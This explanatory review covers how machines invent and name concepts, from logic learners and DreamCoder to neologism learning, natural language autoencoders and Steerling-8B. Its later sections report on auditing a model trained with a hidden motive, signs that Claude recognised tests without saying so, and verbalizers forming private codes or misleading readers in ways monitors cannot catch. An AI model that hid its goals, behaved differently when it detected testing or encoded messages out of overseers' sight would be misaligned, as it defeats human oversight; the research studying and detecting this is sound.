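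In a test on a road network, a logic learner invented a relation for two places joined directly by a road or a one-way street. Two models named it "is_connected". Gentili and colleagues accepted this name as plausible, but it applies equally to places joined by a long route, which was the relation the learner was meant to define.

In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent the predicates as well as name them. Given examples and counterexamples, the model proposes a named predicate and defines it in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog runs the definition on the examples and returns the results for positive and negative cases separately, so that the model can revise its proposal. An older logic learner, Aleph, then uses the new predicates to write the final rules. ADVENT stores successful predicates for later tasks.

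The test used nine poker hands, such as a straight or a full house. Yu and colleagues disguised each hand as a train and its cards as cars, and the language model they checked did not recognise the game. They averaged the results over seven language models:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 hands |
| With predicates from a language model, unchecked | 58% |
| With the language model criticising its own predicates | 73% |
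| With Prolog checks (ADVENT) | 80% |
| With Prolog checks but no stored predicates | 67% |

Aleph fails by itself because it cannot require two cards to be distinct, which is necessary even to define a pair. It also cannot invent predicates, so the comparison shows that invention helps, but not that a language model invents predicates better than POPPI or Metagol would. When Yu and colleagues gave each card a fixed position in the hand, Aleph by itself learned six of the nine.

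Stored predicates helped most with poker hands that combine simpler ones. The success rate for a straight flush rose from 63% to 94% because the model could reuse its predicates for a straight and a flush. The rate for a plain flush fell from 100% to 91%, probably because the stored predicates distracted the model.

ADVENT's rule for one pair is that the hand has a duplicate rank. The rule is easy to read but wrong as a definition of the poker hand, since three of a kind also has a duplicate rank. It passed because the counterexamples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands. A reader who knows poker will notice the mistake, but in an unfamiliar field, a reader could miss the same kind of mistake because the concept has a clear name.

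### When a written definition is hard to understand

According to Cropper and colleagues, people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. This is true of the three rules for "great-grandparent" but less true of the 32-call form of DreamCoder's sorting program. Ellis and colleagues call that form cryptic, although it is just as symbolic as the five-call version and computes the same thing.

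To understand the shorter version, a reader has to know what "nth largest" does, and its definition depends on other functions, four layers deep in all. This is easy if the functions have familiar names, but if they have placeholder names, the reader has to trace each one back to the starting operations. Compression therefore makes a program easier to read only if people can understand each stored function separately.

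Opaque names appear even in small programs. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) had a logic learner work out how to merge two sorted lists. It invented a relation named "merger_1", which repeatedly compares two numbers until one list runs out. From the name, a reader can tell only that the relation has something to do with merging. Ai and colleagues also report earlier evidence that learned rules can help or harm people's understanding, depending on the rules' length and the effort needed to carry them out. A short recursive rule may take many steps to apply by hand.

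Better wording does not necessarily make invented predicates easier to understand. When Muggleton and colleagues had language models explain programs with five invented predicates, people who read the explanations did no better than people who taught themselves.

Some useful relations may have no good name. Gentili and colleagues describe a system that analysed a database of people and films and derived an unnamed relation between genres and languages. The suggested label, "genre_lang", identifies the two things the relation connects but not how they are connected. The concept is still obscure even though its definition is an exact table of which pairs are related.

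Symbols also need grounding in raw data. The family learner is given a list of who is whose mother, and ADVENT is given the rank and suit of every card. If the input is a photograph, another system has to supply these facts, and it can make the same mistakes that a bottleneck model makes when it scores concepts. Small errors add up, as they did with the Sudoku boards. If a network identifies each parent correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three links to a great-grandparent right only 86% of the time, even though the rule is perfect.

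Some systems combine the two steps. Gentili and colleagues mention NeSy-π, which uses neural networks to process complex scenes and invents new predicates from the results, and NeSyGPT, which adapts a vision-language model to extract symbols from raw data and then learns rules about them. DreamCoder avoids the problem in its drawing tasks because it can run a program and compare its output with the target picture. This works for simple line drawings, but few photographs have a short program that reproduces them.

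### The vocabulary gap

POPPI, DreamCoder and ADVENT all add terms to their vocabularies, so they are the obvious counterexamples to Cao and Yang's view that current AI systems have a vocabulary gap.

DreamCoder meets both of Cao and Yang's conditions for a worthwhile new concept. It keeps only functions that shorten programs by more than their own length, and its function for the nth largest number let the search find a program that sorts. Cao and Yang make a partial exception for DreamCoder and Stitch, but object that these systems work only in formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks and with a test of success supplied by people.

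Machines can extend their vocabulary, and the disagreement is about how widely they can do so without help. ADVENT goes slightly beyond DreamCoder by using a language model's general knowledge in the search for new predicates. But it still invents a predicate only when a built-in check finds the existing ones inadequate, and it was tested on only one card game. Yu and colleagues also counted a run as successful only if it produced the rule they expected, so a run that produced an unexpected but useful concept instead would not have counted.

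Cao and Yang's thought experiment about the concept of number is hard to carry out because current language models have learned about numbers from their training data. Someone would have to train a model on data that leaves out numbers.

Cao and Yang's second argument, which they call the verifier gap, is harder to answer. They argue that the value of a new concept may become apparent only in problems that nobody can yet state, so no existing test can measure it. Negative numbers, for example, gave meaning to subtractions that had previously been impossible. DreamCoder keeps a function only if it shortens programs for tasks it has already solved, so it would discard a concept whose uses all lay in the future. The flush results and the logic learners' trouble with irrelevant relations show that keeping every concept is not a solution either. Cao and Yang suggest having many systems explore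 in different directions and preserve some concepts that do not seem useful yet.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat built AM and EURISKO, programs that generated their own concepts and conjectures. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that these programs addressed a challenge that remains unresolved: how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

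## Putting a network's concepts into words

A feature in a language model has neither a definition nor a name, unlike an invented rule, which has a definition even when nobody has a good name for it.

### Labels written by a language model

Researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons in 2023, and others have since labelled millions of sparse autoencoder features in much the same way. One language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for them, such as "mentions of animals". Another model uses the label to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

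A label's score depends on which new passages are used to test it. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs but has the label "mentions of animals". The test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, one of which mentions a cat. Predictions from the label are right for 99 of the 100 passages. If passages about cats and horses replace the 50 random ones, the predictions are right for only 50. Separate features for cats and for horses could get the same label and score just as well on the test with random passages. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is about this problem of one explanation describing many features.

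Labels can also be too narrow. If a feature responds to legal citations in general, but its ten strongest examples all come from the US Supreme Court, the label will probably mention only that court. A feature may also fail to respond to many passages that fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines this problem, called low sensitivity. A label based only on inputs also leaves out how the feature affects the model's output.

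### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a more basic objection to familiar labels, starting from the premise that machines and people form different concepts. They argue that a familiar name encourages researchers to assume a match that may not exist. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a small M, for machine, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from the human one.

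They want researchers to coin neologisms, or new words, for such concepts. A successful new word must be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. "Doomscroll" falls between the two. A learner must also be able to grasp the concept with some help, a condition they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

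Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title.

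Another objection is that the concepts of machines and people will converge as models improve. One reply is that the gap is more likely to widen, because a system that outperforms people must be doing something they do not yet know how to do. This reply is convincing for Go and chess programs, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models, which learn most of their concepts from human writing.

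### How to train a new word

A language model receives each word or piece of a word as an embedding. Neologism learning adds one new embedding and trains nothing else:

1. Add a new word to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Take a collection of questions and add a request containing the new word to each one, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
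3. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept, usually written by a stronger model, and with an ordinary answer that does not.
4. Adjust the new embedding so that the first answer becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to the second.

The model's other weights stay frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma, a small language model from Google. One new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

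The researchers meant another word to capture one of Gemma's own concepts. Gemma scored several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. Requests for "extremely" good answers in this new sense produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The "extremely not" good answers included refusals, although the training had never used the word with "not".

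Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts with a newer Gemma model. They trained each word on 700 questions with three answers each, and tested it on 100 other questions. Their measure is the share of the behaviour gap that a word closes:

(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

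For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A word that reduced the average to 10 sentences would close 32.9/41.7, or 79%, of the gap. Values above 100% mean that the word moved the average past that of the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
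| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The other two columns test the definition the model gives for each word.

People can define all seven concepts in a few words of English. Hewitt and colleagues also tried a concept that is harder to define, answers that are more probable than a reference answer under Gemini, a larger Google model. A new word for this concept succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. They trained this word together with words for "short" and "numerical" so that the three could be combined. For all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined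 measure of success and the examples 0.39. For short answers alone, the examples did better, at 92% against 74%.

### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

After training a word, researchers can ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues call the answer a self-verbalization. It may be a list of synonyms or a longer description, and the model isn't trained to give either. When they asked Gemma to describe the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

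Such an answer could be a guess, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. They call this plug-in evaluation. On average, long descriptions closed 83% of the gap and the first synonym closed 25%.

A Gemini model helped write the long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, along with nearly identical questions about Gemma's ordinary answers, and Gemini condensed the responses into one prompt. Gemini could therefore pick up on how Gemma wrote as well as what it wrote about the word. A description can also score highly without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap. It includes an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, but a random string is quite different from a plausible mistake.

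In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. The list included "lack", now the best-known of these synonyms. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The phrase also cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been given the new word.

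Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models much as another word does, though people see the two as unrelated. The researchers relied on their own judgement that people would not take "lack" to mean "brief". They also tested the word in only one kind of request, whereas real synonyms are interchangeable in many sentences.

Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the word the embedding started from more than the concept it was trained to represent. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as its synonyms. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap.

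The long descriptions use only ordinary English and come close to the trained words, which suggests that existing words can convey much of a concept. But most of the concepts in this test came from people, so the test does not show how well a model could describe a concept that people lack.

### Learning a word from its definition

People can often learn a word from a definition, without seeing any examples. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried the same with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They collected texts that define a concept, replaced its name with a new token, and trained only that token's embedding to make the texts more probable. The embedding could simply memorise a single text, but training on many different definitions requires it to fit them all.

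Their first concept was hallucination, language models' tendency to make up plausible answers. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions and varied one instruction. With no instruction, the model made up 28.7% of its answers. Telling it not to generate the new token lowered this to 21.9%, and telling it to generate the token raised it to 31.2%. The token had the expected effect, but it did not make the model more reliable. The share of correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" reduced made-up answers slightly more, to 19.1%.

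The token was more useful for recasting, in which a teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá tested it on 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English.

| Instruction to the model | Recasts when there is a mistake | Corrects when there is no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
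| The new token | 62% | 54% |
| All the definitions in the prompt | 94% | 90% |

Including the definitions produced the most recasting, but it also led the model to "correct" almost every sentence that was already right. It also interfered with an instruction to keep the conversation going with a question, which the model followed 63% of the time with the definitions and 98% of the time with the token.

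Sastre and Rosá tested what one embedding can hold by training a token on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, an imaginary landmark in Montevideo. The model learned that it was a famous tower connected with the city, but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. For the Eiffel Tower, which the model already knew, the token brought back accurate facts. An embedding can therefore retrieve knowledge that is already in the model, but it stores new details poorly.

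### Turning activations into text

Neologism learning needs examples that show the concept, so someone has to choose a behaviour first. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from an activation instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces an activation, AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared error

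‖h − AR(z)‖²

The original model stays frozen. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair must compress an activation and rebuild it, but the first half passes English text to the second instead of a list of feature strengths.

Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers begin with summaries of ordinary texts. Another Claude model writes these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each text. The researchers then train the verbalizer to write the summaries and the reconstructor to turn them into activations. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts with the smallest error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same texts.

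Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

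The objective does not require z to be readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. With the first stage, the text remained readable, although the writing got worse as training went on.

### What auditors found with the method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to investigate Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The verbalizer's texts referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

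They also edited the text to test whether it was connected to the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the verbalizer's text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

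That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose, and texts from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. Since the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, its texts may also reflect information in its own weights as well as in the activation. This makes it harder to claim that a particular activation contains what the text describes, though it isn't a problem for an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

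Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. The texts contained such signs in 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the signs generally became less common when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and more or less common when they changed Claude's activations in the corresponding direction. They consider the percentages useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often Claude recognises one.

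Later work provides further evidence that a verbalizer's text can contain information that is missing from the surrounding passage. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The secret word appeared in the verbalizers' text at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizers had been trained on the unaltered models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and put the difference into words. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. The verbalizer could not have copied the word from the passage, though it might sometimes have inferred it from the hints.

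### Invented details

The texts often contain false statements. For the rabbit couplet, the verbalizer's text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that statements were more reliable if they recurred at several nearby words. They advise reading the texts for themes and checking anything important by another method.

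This is possible because training favours any text that helps the reconstructor reduce its error, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains. A false detail is not penalised if the reconstructor ignores it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how often the reconstructor ignores details by changing one specific statement at a time to a false alternative. Across 1,517 statements from a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that was known to be in the activation. But paraphrasing the text did little harm to the reconstructions, while hiding its content words made them much worse, so they seem to depend mainly on the general subject.

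False statements can even help reconstruction. Dingeto used artificial texts whose exact content was known and found that the two networks developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of that wording but still used the true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own models by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the team found little evidence of codes.

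The summaries used in the first stage also affect how plausible the system's statements are. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version that started from entirely implausible summaries. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the usual version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

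*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "Monday" and "Friday" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but a person who reads the text gets the wrong day. The proof covers any consistent relabelling of texts.

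Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn in practice. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then changed one or two details in each to make false ones, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. Another language model tried to pick out the true account using only the verbalizer's text. Let A be the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, and A₀ the same share when the reader gets the text for a different conversation. The gain is

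(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is 0 if the text does not help and 1 if the reader is always right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was about 12%. With the conversation itself instead of the verbalizer's text, the same reader gained 92% to 100%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the gains were 58% to 74%. The texts were therefore much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at settling the details. The label "mentions of animals" had the same weakness, since it separated dogs from random passages but not from cats.

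People can easily check a conversation without reading activations, so Denamganaï also tested whether the verbalizers could report something the conversation does not reveal. He gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, to find out when the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the verbalizers' texts never mentioned the hint. This is a serious limitation for oversight, where the aim is to learn what a transcript leaves out. The tests used models with 7 and 12 billion weights, and larger models may do better.

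These failures do less damage when auditors confirm the ideas independently, as they did in the Russian case. The same is true of hypotheses from sparse autoencoders. Dingeto proposes changing the original model instead by training it with extra classifiers that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then got those facts right almost every time in the artificial texts, but only about 45% of the time on a small pretrained model.

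### Concepts that span several tokens

Methods called lenses take less computation. They read an activation by ranking the words in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activation promotes each one. Lenses need little or no training, but they show only one token at a time. When a model infers "black hole" from a description of gravity strong enough to trap light, a lens may show "black", which could also be the start of "black coffee".

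*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method for recovering whole phrases. It takes tokens that an ordinary lens ranks highly and has the model complete each one into a phrase, using the original prompt as context. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt, followed by a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. Since only the phrase varies, the activations on the Paris sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for that phrase. Concept Lens ranks the phrases alongside single words by how closely their directions match the original activation. Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, do not require a text to fit better than alternatives.

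Gong and colleagues tested the method on five models with 2,400 prompts, each requiring an unstated concept as an intermediate step. The expected concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of prompts, depending on the underlying lens. The figure was 21.7% for an earlier method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added the phrase, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time.

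Gong and colleagues also replaced one concept's direction with another's in the middle of a computation. In 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. Random directions produced both changes in less than 2% of trials. This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's answers, although the researchers caution that a model may not always represent the intermediate concept that a prompt seems to require.

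In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to a contradictory one. For the contradictory puzzle, Concept Lens ranked the phrase "contradiction between the statements" highly, although the answer did not mention a contradiction. Concept Lens can find such a phrase only if the model can write it as a candidate. If a concept has no established phrase, the method can at best return the nearest existing phrase.

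## Language models built to compute through concepts

Developers can also build named concepts into a language model during training, so that nobody has to search its activations for them afterwards. This applies the bottleneck design to text, which is harder than applying it to bird classification because a language model has to predict the next word on any subject, and no short list of concepts covers every subject.

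### From classifying text to writing it

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues began with classifiers. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class of text, such as positive restaurant reviews. A small embedding model then scored each text by its similarity to each concept. Scoring 560,000 texts this way took about 1.6 hours, while labelling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

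Some of the similarity scores were wrong, so the researchers set a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had listed that concept for a different class. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average across four datasets, to within 0.6 points of ordinary models. But it also adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. If "amazing flavors" is listed for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food gets a training score of zero for that concept. The concept's score then partly indicates whether the review is positive, which is a form of leakage.

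For text generation, Sun and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The last layer of an ordinary language model produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which an output layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sun and colleagues placed two sets of neurons between these layers, one with a neuron for each named concept and one with unnamed neurons. The output layer receives both. The unnamed neurons are a side channel, but the model could not generate text without them because it had at most 14 named concepts. For news, the four concepts were world, sport, business and technology.

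To stop the output layer from getting the concept from the unnamed neurons, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concept from those neurons, and trained the neurons to make its predictions no better than chance. They then tested the model by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0 and generating 100 tokens. A separate classifier judged whether the text matched the chosen concept.

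| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Text matches the chosen concept | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| The same, without the extra classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity of the concept model's text | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of an ordinary model's text | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The concept model did worse on three of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues consider these differences small, because text that lacks fluency can score around 500. The named concepts control the text's topic or mood, but the unnamed neurons still supply almost everything else.

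### Steerling-8B's sum of concepts

The AI company Guide Labs tried to give named concepts a much larger role. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and in June it published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 discovered during training.

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B fills in blocks of 64 masked tokens, in any order within a block. Guide Labs chose this approach partly because concepts often span several words.

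For each token, the model's 32 layers produce a hidden state h. One small network then estimates the probability kᵢ that labelled concept i is present, and another estimates the probability uⱼ for each discovered concept j. Every concept has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The model rebuilds the hidden state as

h̄ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where ε, the residual, is whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer multiplies h̄ by a list of weights W_y for each token y and adds up the products. The token's score is therefore a sum too, and labelled concept i contributes exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y).

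Suppose h is (2, 1). The model gives the labelled concept "cooking" a probability of 0.8 and a vector of (1, 0.5), which contributes (0.8, 0.4). A discovered concept has a probability of 0.5 and a vector of (2, 0), which contributes (1, 0). The residual is then (0.2, 0.6). If the weights for the token "oven" are (3, 1), its score is 7, of which "cooking" supplies 2.8, the discovered concept 3 and the residual 1.2. Deleting the "cooking" term while keeping the other terms fixed would lower the score by 2.8.

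In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" are among the concepts that contribute most to the answer. To keep such explanations short, the final model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts per token.

### Labelling 11 billion passages

Guide Labs produced the labels automatically:

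1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups that a language model judged incoherent.
3. A language model named and described each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,000 concepts.
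4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

The labels became somewhat less relevant at each step. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50, and the smaller model's labels, the kind used to train Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94.

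Guide Labs also tested the concept names on people. Nine participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, participants rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These results are good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but they do not test whether the concept vectors inside Steerling-8B have the same meanings.

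### Training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from h̄.

The second compares the concept probabilities with the labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token, so the model combines its probabilities for all the tokens t:

P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

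If a passage has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. A high probability at any one token is enough to match the label.

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts in the labels. The fourth penalises correlations between the labelled and discovered parts, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

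Training also randomly drops out some of the residual so that the model relies on it less. To limit leakage, training at first gives the output layer the concept values from the labels, then gradually switches to the model's own estimates.

### Naming a discovered concept

The discovered concepts have no labels. To interpret one, researchers multiply its vector by the output weights of every token and look at the tokens whose scores it raises most. If these tokens share a theme, researchers name the concept after it. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages, for typing errors and for numbers written as words.

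Discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled concepts. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear and useful. The method works best for concepts tied to particular words. It shows what a concept makes the model write, but not which inputs activate it. The reported examples were missing from the list of labels, but people already had concepts for all of them.

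Guide Labs points out that its fixed list of labels avoids the variation between training runs that affects sparse autoencoders. But the list does not determine the 101,196 discovered concepts, so those could still vary from run to run.

### What the company measured

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of token scores. It calculates this share by dividing the total absolute size of the labelled and discovered contributions by the same total with the residual included. This measure can understate the residual's influence. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is (5 + 4)/10, or 90%, yet the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. The 87.6% also includes discovered concepts, so the share for labelled concepts alone is smaller.

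Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in new text. The company tests detection against labels from its own automatic system, so the score measures agreement with those labels, whether or not they are correct.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The company estimates that the comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which used about twice as much. It scored lower than LLaDA 8B (61.8%), which also used about twice as much, and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%), which used four times as much.

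These models differ in many ways besides their use of concepts, so comparing otherwise similar models is more informative. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, using both left-to-right and masked designs. The models with the layer had slightly higher prediction error, and the gap did not grow with more computation.

The company claims that models become more readable as they grow. With more computation, the small models detected labelled concepts better, kept labelled and discovered concepts more separate, and relied less on the residual. The tokens that each concept promoted also matched its label better, as judged by a language model. Steerling-8B came close to the values predicted from the small models on three of these measures and did better than predicted on separation.

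The evidence for this trend is limited. The small models covered only a thirtyfold range of computation, and Steerling-8B, the only large model, used almost 250 times as much as the largest of them. The trend may also depend on the measure. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier report from the same company, found that concept detection measured by AUC stayed flat as models grew. None of the four measures tests whether people understand the larger models' explanations better.

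### Removing the residual

Ismail and colleagues described a design with no residual, so every prediction came entirely from labelled and discovered concepts. Guide Labs later tested this choice on a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Without the residual, the concept share was 100% by definition, but the model's prediction error stayed much higher throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

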